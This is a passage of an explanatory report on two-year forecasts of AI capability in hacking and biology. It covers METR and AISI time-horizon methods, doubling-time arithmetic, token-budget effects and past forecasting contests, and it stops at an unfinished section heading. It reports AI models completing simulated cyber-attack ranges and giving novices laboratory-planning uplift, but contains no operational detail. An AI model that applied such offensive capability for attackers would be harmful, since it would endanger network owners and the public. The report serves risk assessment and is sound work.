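# Two-year forecasts of AI capability in cyber and biology, and whether current estimates are too low

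## What a two-year capability forecast claims, and what "conservative" means

An AI capability forecast is an estimate of what AI systems will be able to do by a given date. Governments, AI companies and independent researchers all publish them. The forecasts in this report look about two years ahead, and most concern hacking or biology, two fields in which a capable system could help someone do serious damage. Many of these forecasts were too low, because AI models reached some level of skill sooner than the forecasters expected. Others were too high. The low forecasts raise the question of whether readers should assume that today's forecasts are also too low and adjust them upward.

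A lot hangs on what the forecast was about in the first place.

### Test scores, uplift and harm

A prediction that AI will be "good at hacking" in two years could be about test scores, uplift, or harm in the world. A test score might be the number of tasks a model solves on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score AI systems. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise use. Harm in the world would include break-ins that would not otherwise have happened. Here, "capability" means what a system can do in a stated test setup, so a capability forecast is a forecast about tests, though readers often take it for a forecast of harm.

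The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model can safely attempt a multi-step attack. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview completed both of the institute's ranges. Anyone who had forecast this would have correctly predicted a test score. But the simulated networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. AISI says its evidence does not settle how such skills would carry over to defended, real-world systems.

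In biology, Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* describes a comparison in which non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for an advanced laboratory procedure as non-experts with only the internet. This large uplift in writing plans does not establish that the same people could carry out the work at a bench, let alone that any of them would want to hurt someone.

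A higher score also doesn't guarantee any uplift. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which AI slowed experienced programmers down by 19% on complex coding tasks, although they believed it was speeding them up. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI coping with much shorter research tasks than the popular benchmark charts imply, and that the gap is widening. However, staff may hand over harder tasks as models improve, which would hold success rates down even while capability rose. Still, Naam is comparing a forecast of scores with a record of use, and the two can differ even if both are accurate.

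Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* between when a capability exists, when it is deployed, and when it affects society. (Language models did the primary drafting of this RAND report, under human direction and review.) In the report's hypothetical example, a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

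### Time horizons and the arithmetic of doubling

Many recent forecasts rest on one measure, the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), introduced the 50% version at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. For most tasks METR pays human experts to do the work and times them; for some it has no reliable timings and relies on estimates instead. It then runs the AI system on the same tasks, six times each. It fits a curve that relates the system's chance of success to the human time. In simplified form the curve is

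P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a human needs, b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives one half.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people; the system itself usually works much faster. The 50% success rate used to set the horizon is an average across tasks, and the odds on individual tasks can be very different. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR (2026) puts those for visual computer use 40 to 100 times lower than those for software. The estimates are also imprecise. Claude Opus 4.5's was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence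 interval from under two hours to over twenty.

The trend is firmer than any single point on it. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. That figure is the doubling time. If d stands for the doubling time in months, and d stays constant, then over 24 months the horizon grows by a factor of

2^(24/d)

Suppose, as an invented example, that a system today has a horizon of 30 minutes and the estimated doubling time, d, is 6 months. The horizon doubles four times in two years, which multiplies it by 16, so the forecast is 8 hours. If the true doubling time is 4 months, the horizon doubles six times and reaches 32 hours. If it is 8 months, the horizon doubles three times and reaches only 4 hours. A two-month error in d therefore makes the forecast either four times too low or two times too high. When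 forecasts extend an exponential trend, underestimates should look larger than overestimates, even if errors about the doubling time are perfectly balanced.

### The setup behind a score

A forecast of a score is incomplete unless it specifies the test conditions. Scores can depend heavily on elicitation, which is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance through tools, prompts and surrounding software. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments, when run with specialised surrounding software, and 62.7% with the benchmark's neutral software, so a forecast of 80% would have been too low for the first setup and too high for the second.

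The token budget, which matters in the same way, is the amount of text a model may read and write during one task, counted in word fragments called tokens. AISI caps the budget in its time-horizon tests to keep models comparable, and accepts that the results therefore understate what the models can do.

Benchmarks can also saturate, meaning that systems score so high that the benchmark no longer separates them. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test, which leaves no room to measure further improvement on that test. Sarma and colleagues observe that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so a benchmark may saturate before a two-year forecast comes due. In 2026, METR declared measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks. The title of its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,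 Shetty and colleagues, 2026), goes on to say that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Progress remained exponential on some capabilities, but when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

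### Three ways of making a forecast

The simplest method is to extend a trend, as in the doubling example. This requires past measurements and an assumption that the pace will hold. AISI warns that its own fitted curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law. Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, thinks the method works best for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. *What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) cites a 2016 table of what AI could and could not do. The table omits programming, mathematics and question answering, which by 2025 were the abilities people noticed most in AI. Erdil's examples span about a decade, though, so they are less relevant to two-year forecasts.

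A forecaster can use more of the evidence by linking several measures in one statistical model. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* suggests that a shared underlying "capability" factor may explain some of this. The forecaster can estimate that factor for each system from many scores, project it forward, and convert the projection into an expected score on the benchmark of interest. This helps when that benchmark has few past results. It fails if scores on different benchmarks stop rising together, for instance because developers train hard on coding and the gains do not carry over to biology.

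The remaining method is to ask specialists in the field or superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. They can consider factors that trend lines leave out, but their answers also depend on how the question is worded. In a survey of AI researchers cited by Sarma and colleagues, the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. The median date for the full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same thing, was 2116.

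### Judging a forecast afterwards

Once the outcome is known, we can say whether the central estimate was too low or too high, and measure the error in either capability or time. In the invented example with a true doubling time of 4 months, the forecast of 8 hours was too low by a factor of four. The system reached 8 hours after 16 months, so the forecast was also eight months late. Percentage scores complicate measuring the error because they stop at 100%, so a forecast of 90% can be at most ten points too low.

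A careful forecaster also gives a range. In January 2026 the forecasting researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted what METR's longest 50% time horizon would be at the end of that year. As she recounts in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster should miss a range between those percentiles two times in five, so a single miss would be unsurprising. Within weeks METR estimated that a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Most of the year remained, and one more doubling would reach her median. She now guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by December.

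Probability forecasts are harder to score. Epoch AI analyzed a survey of 421 people on AI progress in 2025. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high, and OpenAI did raise it. One such event can't show that the 30% forecast was wrong, but it is some evidence against it. A rival forecaster who had said 60% gave the outcome twice the probability, so the odds should shift towards that rival by a factor of two. A long run of forecasts would give much stronger evidence. If ten independent 30% forecasts were all well calibrated, eight or more would come true only about once in 600 tries. Forecasts about AI are seldom independent, however. One unexpectedly strong year can make many of them wrong in the same direction, so ten such misses may be little more evidence than one.

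### Two meanings of "conservative"

Cotra called her January forecast "much too conservative", by which she meant too low. People who work on safety often use the word to mean nearly the opposite. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons. Many would call that decision conservative because it allowed for more capability than anyone had demonstrated. A security official who hears that an estimate is conservative may therefore conclude that it leaves a margin for error, when the speaker meant that it is too low.

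From here on, an estimate is conservative if the capability turns out to be greater, or arrives sooner, than estimated. A precautionary assumption means planning for more capability than one expects, because being unprepared would do more harm than over-preparing. Sarma and colleagues compare it to defence planning, where officials prepare for an attack without first agreeing that it is likely. A precautionary assumption is not a forecast, so it isn't proved wrong if the capability never arrives.

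The distinction affects how to score forecasts of OpenAI's rating. If the company raised the rating partly out of caution, respondents who said 30% may have misjudged its caution as much as the technology. Epoch AI gives this reading some support, because it thinks respondents overestimated the company's incentive to underreport risk. But it puts more weight on their having underestimated how much AI could help non-experts.

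Under this definition, nobody can observe today whether a forecast for 2028 is conservative. Calling it conservative is a second forecast, about the error in the first, and needs an argument to support it.

### The argument for raising estimates

The argument runs as follows:

1. When outcomes came in, past forecasts of AI capability turned out too low more often than too high, or by wider margins.
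2. A lasting cause, such as a habit among forecasters or a flaw in their methods, produced those errors, and chance did not.
3. The people who make today's forecasts have not already corrected for that cause.
4. Today's forecasts concern the same sort of quantity as the past ones, over a similar stretch of time, so the old error carries over.
5. Therefore today's forecasts are probably conservative, and a reader should raise them.

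Its supporters can cite *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, in which the commentator Zvi notes that METR's team had not expected the roughly twofold acceleration of AI research that it reported at Anthropic in November 2026. Repeated surprises are stronger evidence for the second premise than any single one. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes two models that beat a forecaster's expectations. That alone was little evidence, since some models will always be large jumps, but the next model beat expectations too.

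In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra judged that AI was reaching the milestones she had set in January about 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but she doubted that she should "mechanically increase" her probabilities for more extreme events. She had chosen the milestones partly because they were easy to specify, and tasks that are easy to specify are also easier for AI.

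## Forecasts of general test scores, 2021 to 2026

The belief that AI forecasts run low comes largely from one contest. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The two most relevant here are MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics contests, and MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), a set of multiple-choice exam questions that range from high school to professional level. The other two tested video recognition and whether image classifiers could withstand pictures altered to fool them.

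### The 2021 contest

Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters according to their accuracy. The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%. These were the central forecasts for MATH, with the scores that followed:

| Date | Forecast made in 2021 | Best score by then |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% |
| June 2024 | 31% | at least 69.6% |
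| June 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% |

The last figure comes from a separate question on the forecasting website Metaculus, *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021), which resolved at the start of 2025.

The two-year forecast was nearly 49 points too low. The forecasters expected the best score to reach 50% around the middle of 2025, but Google's Minerva model reached it in June 2022, about three years earlier. Their range for 2025, about 40% to 60%, was also far too narrow.

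The first-year errors were smaller on the other benchmarks. The forecast for MMLU was 57.1%, and the actual score was 67.5%. For video recognition, the forecast was 73.0% and the score was 75.3%. The forecast of 70.4% for the doctored images was too high, as the best system scored 66.6%. Two of the four results, MATH and MMLU, fell outside the forecasters' 90% probability ranges. According to Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters had thought any MATH score above 20% was extremely unlikely.

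The size of the first MATH miss was partly luck. Google published Minerva's score on the day the question closed, and the previous record was about 7%. Had Google published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Timing does not explain the error in the two-year forecast, because by June 2023 the record was more than three times what the forecasters had expected.

The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the average payout was about $20 a question, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter. One participant, Eli Lifland, thought there was a 40% chance that the MMLU result would have fallen inside his 90% range if the limit had been looser. He thought the MATH result would very likely still have fallen outside it. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a well-regarded forecasting group, around $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score with no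 limit on the range. The 50.3% reached in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. Steinhardt had expected even lower scores than the Hypermind forecasters, and had found their 52% forecast for 2025 surprisingly high.

Earlier forecasts did not consistently err in the same direction. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-making foundation, cites a July 2021 review of 64 resolved questions about AI, which found weak, inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected more progress than occurred. In a 2016 survey that Planned Obsolescence describes, AI researchers were too optimistic about games and robotics and too pessimistic about language and programming. When the organisers repeated the survey in mid-2022, researchers thought a system that could write a high-school history essay was years away, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do it within months.

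The low forecasts are concentrated among those about language models, mostly after 2021. This narrows the claim, but it is still relevant to hacking and biology because the systems that now worry people in those fields are also language models.

### The second round

Steinhardt responded to the first results by making his own forecasts, which he explains in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* (2022). He and his research group spent an hour on them in July 2022. The MATH record had risen by 2.9 points a month since early 2021, and another year at that pace would have taken it to 85%. But progress on a benchmark usually slows after a first big leap, so he assumed 60% of the old pace, which gave 71%. The group also added up likely improvements, such as better ways of choosing among a model's many attempted answers and more training on mathematical text, and again got 71%.

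He listed his own past underestimates as a reason to go higher. Then he saw that the Metaculus crowd was at 74%, and raised his median from 71% to 73%. The result was 69.6%, so the change made his forecast slightly less accurate. This is a small example of the upward correction that people now propose for AI forecasts in general.

For MMLU his median was 82%, and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. The two outcomes fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his forecasts, which were much better than anyone's the year before. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, judged the Metaculus crowd slightly better than himself, based on its forecasts from the day he made his own. However, the forecast listed beside the MATH result in Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* was too high. Its median is 76.3% and the middle half of its distribution runs from 70.7% to 79.5%,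 and the actual score fell below that range.

The Hypermind forecasters also tried again. They did reasonably well on MATH, where their median was 64.1% when Steinhardt looked. Their median on MMLU was 72.5%, although he calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models would give about 74%. GPT-4's score again fell far outside their range. One participant later commented that he had stayed out of the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's result many months before the public did. Outsiders were therefore partly forecasting the content of unpublished work.

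A larger group, of 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, forecast and argued with each other over four months in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote about it with the Forecasting Research Institute. They forecast MATH and MMLU scores for 2024 and 2030, so Steinhardt could not score them against the 2023 results. He compared their forecasts with newer Metaculus forecasts instead. Outcomes should exceed a well-calibrated forecaster's 95th percentile 5% of the time. Metaculus gave a 25% chance that the 2024 MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance for MMLU. For the AI experts, the figures were 15% and 30%.

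By this test, both groups' forecasts were too low, the superforecasters' more so. The test is weak because it judges one crowd's forecast against another's, and the crowd used as the standard had just forecast too high on MATH. Later results also suggest the forecasts were too low. The AI experts' median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80%, and the best score by the end of that year was 94.8%, though some of that gain may have come after the forecasts' deadline. The superforecasters' first forecasts had been much less accurate. They had not allowed for Minerva's large improvement, and their 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%.

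Steinhardt's own forecasts clearly improved. He thought the experts did better than he had expected because they were now writing down numbers, with a small reward for accuracy, whereas he had previously judged their views from hallway conversations. He also suspected that experts who volunteer a forecast are more likely to be right.

I would not lean too hard on any of this as a ranking of groups — two benchmarks in one year cannot support one.

 

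Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses. The second round also covered only one year. Over a longer period, even the best-performing forecasters guessed too low. In July 2022, the Metaculus crowd expected a MATH score of 88% in June 2025, but the record passed 88% before 2025 began.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

Recent forecasts on newer tests have also been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a group of specialists, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The panel's median forecast for 2026 was a score of 14% on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one of the benchmark's problem sets, more than double the forecast, though that set may be easier than the others.

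In April and May 2026 the institute asked respondents to forecast the best 80% time horizon at the end of the year, and the medians were 3 to 3.5 hours. On 8 May the reported figure was already 3 hours 6 minutes, with almost eight months left. The horizon would end the year at 3.5 hours only if its doubling time lengthened to more than three and a half years. If it kept doubling every seven months, the slower of METR's estimated rates, it would reach about 6.7 hours. Some respondents may have answered before the May figure came out, and estimates for single models are imprecise, but the medians still left very little room for growth.

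Not every recent survey shows this. In the AI Digest survey for 2025, Epoch AI found most median forecasts fairly close to the outcome.

The panel's forecasts for 2030 are harder to use, because it also worked with broad scenarios. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* quotes the slowest scenario, in which AI can automate basic research tasks, produce mediocre creative work and help plan a vacation by the end of 2030. A capability counts only if it is cheap and reliable by the standards of a human professional. The critique points out that respondents could not choose a scenario with less progress than this. A count of votes for slow progress would therefore combine people with quite different expectations.

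### Extending a trend across many benchmarks

A forecast for one benchmark can fail because of one model, as the MATH forecast did with Minerva. Combining many benchmarks makes the record smoother. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using 1,324 scores. Their formula for the score of model m on benchmark b is

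score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how sharply scores rise as capability increases relative to difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that converts any number to a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Because the procedure estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together, it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks.

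On this scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, but rescales the numbers and updates the data continuously.

The fit doesn't use dates, but the capability of the leading models still rises along a roughly straight line, by about 0.55 units a year, which a forecaster can extend. Ho and colleagues backtested this method by extending the trend using only the data available at the start of September 2024 and comparing it with the following year. The forecast was slightly too low. They attribute this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that advanced the frontier after the cutoff was a reasoning model.

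They deliberately chose that date as about the worst moment for the method. A slight miss under those conditions is fairly encouraging for trend extrapolation. But one starting date and one year of outcomes are not enough to estimate a typical two-year error.

The size of the error also depends on which part of the past trend a forecaster extends. When the researchers allowed the trend to bend, they found a break in April 2024, with growth of 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. A forecaster who started from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 1.81 in June 2024 and assumed the slower rate would have predicted about 2.2 for August 2025, when GPT-5 reached 2.65. That gap equals about nine months of progress at the average rate. The break itself is uncertain, because the same method falsely detected one an average of 38% of the time in simulated histories with no acceleration.

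Suppose a benchmark has an α of 3 and the best model today scores 11%. Two years of growth at 0.352 units a year would raise the score to 50%, while two years at 0.689 would raise it to 88%. The same difference in growth would barely change the score on a benchmark that models had nearly mastered. In 2021, MATH was at the bottom of its curve, where a modest error in estimating underlying progress can cause a very large error in the forecast score. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since most models still do badly on them. If so, a forecast that relied on those difficulty estimates would be too low.

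They also extend the line to October 2028, where it reaches about 4.4 units. That converts to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. The conversion is based on models whose horizons were a few hours at most, so 17 weeks is a large extrapolation.

### From scores to uplift

None of these forecasters predicted uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model's help. Someone who knew in 2021 that the MATH record would reach 69.6% two years later still would not have known how much the model would improve people's performance at mathematics.

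Soon after the 2023 question closed, a commenter on *AI forecasting two years in* pointed to a paper in which GPT-4 scored 84.3% on MATH when it could write and run code. Another commenter objected that this should not count, because a script can try a thousand options and find the one that works, which no longer tests problem-solving. Excluding code is sensible for a mathematics test, but a person who wants a problem solved can let the model run code, so the higher score may be more relevant to uplift.

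Other differences have the opposite effect. Ho and colleagues warn that benchmarks often lack realism and that their own collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Their single scale also doesn't capture some specialisation. For example, Claude models do better than it predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. A general capability score therefore gives only a rough idea of a model's skill at hacking or laboratory biology, and an even rougher idea of what a person could do with the model. So a forecast of uplift could be too high even if every forecast of test scores for the same year was too low.

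## The UK AI Security Institute's trend for cyber tasks

AISI measures AI hacking ability directly, so forecasts don't have to infer it from a general capability score. It has also fitted a trend to its measurements, which can easily be extended two years ahead, but the trend keeps changing. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a press release from December 2025, put the doubling time for some cyber tasks at roughly eight months. By February 2026, AISI's internal estimate was 4.7 months, and two models released soon afterwards exceeded both trends.

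### From timed tasks to a doubling time

AISI uses METR's method but applies it to hacking rather than software. It starts with a suite of self-contained exercises in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system. AISI calls the suite "narrow" because the exercises cover only some of the skills that a real attack needs. For more than a third of the tasks, it has recorded times from human experts who completed them, and for the rest it relies on experts' estimates.

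Models then attempt the tasks with at most 2.5 million tokens for each. AISI records how often each model succeeds, fits a curve of success against task length, and reads off the length at which the curve passes 80%. In the simplified curve given earlier, P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), setting P to 0.8 makes (t/h)^b equal to one quarter, so

80% horizon = h / 4^(1/b)

where h is the 50% horizon and b is the steepness. If b is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. If b is 0.7, so that success falls off more gently, it is about a seventh. Anyone who sets one organisation's 80% horizon beside another's 50% horizon can therefore be out by a factor of four or more before any real difference comes in. The doubling time is less sensitive to this choice. As long as b stays the same from model to model, both horizons grow at the same pace, and AISI's estimate of November 2025 was indeed eight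 months for both.

AISI estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's 80% horizon at 16 minutes. The estimate applies only to tasks like those in the suite, run with the same token budget.

The last step brings in dates. AISI takes the models that were the most capable of their time and fits an exponential curve to their horizons. In logarithms the curve is a straight line,

log₂(H) = a + m/d

where H is the horizon, m is the number of months since some starting date, a is the line's height at that date, and d is the doubling time. If the leading models had gone from 5 minutes to 40 minutes in a year, for instance, that would be three doublings, and d would be four months.

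Errors in the human times don't change d if they are proportionally the same at every task length. If the experts' estimates were all twice the true times, for example, every horizon would double but d would stay the same. If the experts overestimated only the long tasks, newer models would seem to have gained more than they had, and d would be too short. This is a concern because AISI has only a few human timings for its longest tasks.

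### Two estimates, three months apart

The December press release showed fast progress even at the slower rate. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* reports that models completed 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in late 2023 and 50% two years later. In 2025, a model also became the first in AISI's tests to complete a task meant for experts with over ten years' experience.

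The February estimate of a 4.7-month doubling time covers the period since late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Because the trend line is fitted to only a handful of models, AISI checked how much it depended on any one of them. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model was left out, so no single model was responsible for the acceleration. The check would not reveal an error that affects all the models, such as an unrepresentative set of long tasks.

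Here is what each doubling time implies for a reader who starts from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes in September 2025, when the model came out, and extends the trend to September 2027:

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Growth in two years | 80% horizon in September 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | November 2025 estimate | 8 times | 2.1 hours |
| 5.0 months | February 2026, slowest result with one model left out | 28 times | 7.4 hours |
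| 4.7 months | February 2026 estimate | 34 times | 9.2 hours |
| 4.1 months | February 2026, fastest result with one model left out | 58 times | 15.4 hours |

The forecast based on the February estimate is more than four times the one based on the November estimate. AISI published no such forecast, so the table tests forecasts that a reader might reasonably have made from its numbers.

### Overtaken within months

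Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored far above both lines. The suite has six tasks of eight hours or more, the longest being 12 hours. AISI found that Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt within the token cap. GPT-5.5 completed five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI lifted the cap. AISI had tested a first version of Mythos Preview in April 2026, about seven months after Sonnet 4.5 was released.

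The test results can't establish whether models had already reached the 9.2-hour horizon projected for September 2027. A horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 80%, and Mythos Preview's success rate never dropped on the long tasks. Without failures, the data can't determine where the curve crosses 80% or how steeply it falls after that, so AISI gives both models very wide upper error bars.

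The lower end is also less certain than solving all six tasks suggests. A model that could do only 80% of all possible eight-hour tasks would still pass a random six of them about 26% of the time (0.8^6 ≈ 0.26). Repeated attempts at the same six tasks add little evidence if a model tends to solve a given task either always or never, as GPT-5 did on most of METR's mid-length tasks.

Using eight hours as Mythos Preview's horizon anyway would imply almost five doublings in seven months, or one every six weeks. Another two years at that pace would bring the horizon to several centuries of full-time human work, which is a good reason not to extrapolate from it.

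AISI's later study, *More compute, more capability*, allows a fairer comparison. It estimates the 80% horizon "at the current frontier" as roughly 2 hours under the same 2.5-million-token cap. Its data on cyber tasks run to models released in April 2026. The eight-month trend would have reached 2 hours in the late summer of 2027, about 16 months too late. The 4.7-month trend was closer but still too low, at about 45 minutes for April 2026.

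Both errors may be somewhat smaller than this. Sonnet 4.5 may not have been the best model at hacking when it came out, in which case the projections started too low. The two AISI studies may also have fitted their curves slightly differently. The 2-hour figure looks odd next to a model that finished every eight-hour task. It is probably a point on a line fitted through several models, and the strongest model can lie well above that line.

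AISI could not tell whether the two spring models marked a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Forecasters who want to correct the trend for its past errors have less than a year of outcomes to work from so far.

### The effect of the token budget

AISI caps usage at 2.5 million tokens because the latest models otherwise succeed so often that no horizon can be calculated. But the cap lowers some scores much more than others.

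Until late 2025, a larger token budget rarely helped much, because models lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a mistake. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests with the security firm Irregular in which larger budgets did help. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and added a tool that condensed earlier work so that the model could keep track of more of it. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. For about 8% of the tasks, models succeeded only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs at the 50-million limit cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. A serious attacker could easily afford that, so a test with a low token cap is a poor measure of what such an attacker could get from the same model.

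A token cap lowers results most on long tasks, because they need more tokens. In AISI's data, models use thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's 80% horizon from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours. The same change increased the frontier estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. This test setting alone thus made a sevenfold difference, as much as 13 months of progress at the trend's 4.7-month doubling time.

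A larger token budget helps newer models more than older ones, so it makes the trend steeper as well as raising its level. For models released over the preceding year, AISI found the trend about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. If the same ratio applied to the February estimate, the doubling time would fall from 4.7 months to 2.9, and two years of growth would rise from 34-fold to almost 290-fold. AISI does not propose a doubling time of 2.9 months, and one year of models is weak evidence for a two-year projection.

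METR (2026) sensibly argues that the raw score is good enough when spending hardly affects it, but that the measure has to account for spending when the effect is strong.

The adjustment does not automatically carry over to other fields. On HealthBench, a test of healthcare tasks, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code, and help little where feedback is weak or slow. Feedback is slow in much laboratory biology, so there is less reason to suspect that token caps hide large gains there. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite, which the averages don't show.

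### Other estimates of the same trend

METR's figures for software are close to AISI's for hacking. AISI applied its method to METR's 80% time horizons for leading models since late 2024 and found a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview included. METR's longer series, which starts in 2019, gave a doubling time of about seven months. The two organisations use different tasks and human timings, so an error in one set of tasks is unlikely to explain the agreement since 2024. But they test many of the same models, and a burst of progress in coding would show up in both sets of results.

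Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, applied METR's method to 291 offensive hacking tasks with the help of ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a doubling time of 9.8 months if the trend starts in 2019 and 5.7 months if it starts in 2024. The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, had 50% horizons of around three hours when given two million tokens.

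The Lyptus study gives both a long-run rate and a recent rate, and a forecaster has to choose between them. GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon is 3.1 hours. From there, the long-run rate gives a horizon of about 17 hours after two years, and the recent rate gives about 57. The long-run rate is based on more data, but much of it comes from models like GPT-2, which had a 30-second horizon in 2019, and developers trained its successors quite differently. After the spring of 2026, the recent rate looks like the better guide, although a forecaster who always uses the most recent period will sometimes mistake a year of unusually fast progress for a trend.

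Raising GPT-5.3 Codex's token budget from two million to ten million increased its time horizon from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Lyptus's researchers take this as a sign that they are still underestimating the rate of progress. The increase alone shows only that they underestimated the level of capability, but AISI's finding that newer models gain more from extra tokens makes their conclusion about the rate plausible.

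A June 2025 analysis applied METR's method to five existing benchmarks and found a similar rate for hacking, with a doubling time of about five months and a 50% horizon of only six minutes for the best models. That analysis was rougher, since each model had one try at each task, the human times relied heavily on AI-assisted estimates, and all the longer tasks came from hacking competitions. Going from six minutes to Lyptus's three hours takes about five doublings, or about two years at the earlier rate, yet the two sets of results are less than a year apart. Some of the gap may be real progress, but the tasks, the timings and the number of attempts also changed. A forecaster can compare the doubling times with some confidence, but a single trend line through the two horizons would be meaningless.

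These trends are all for the best models, most of which people can use only through the companies that run them. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, lag behind. Lyptus estimates the lag at 5.7 months, according to The Decoder. AISI put it at 6 to 10 months in 2025 and has since found it to be shorter. At the rates above, a lag of five or six months is about one doubling, so a two-year forecast for open-weight models should be roughly half the forecast for the best models. That difference is small compared with the disagreement about the doubling time itself.

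### Attacks on whole networks

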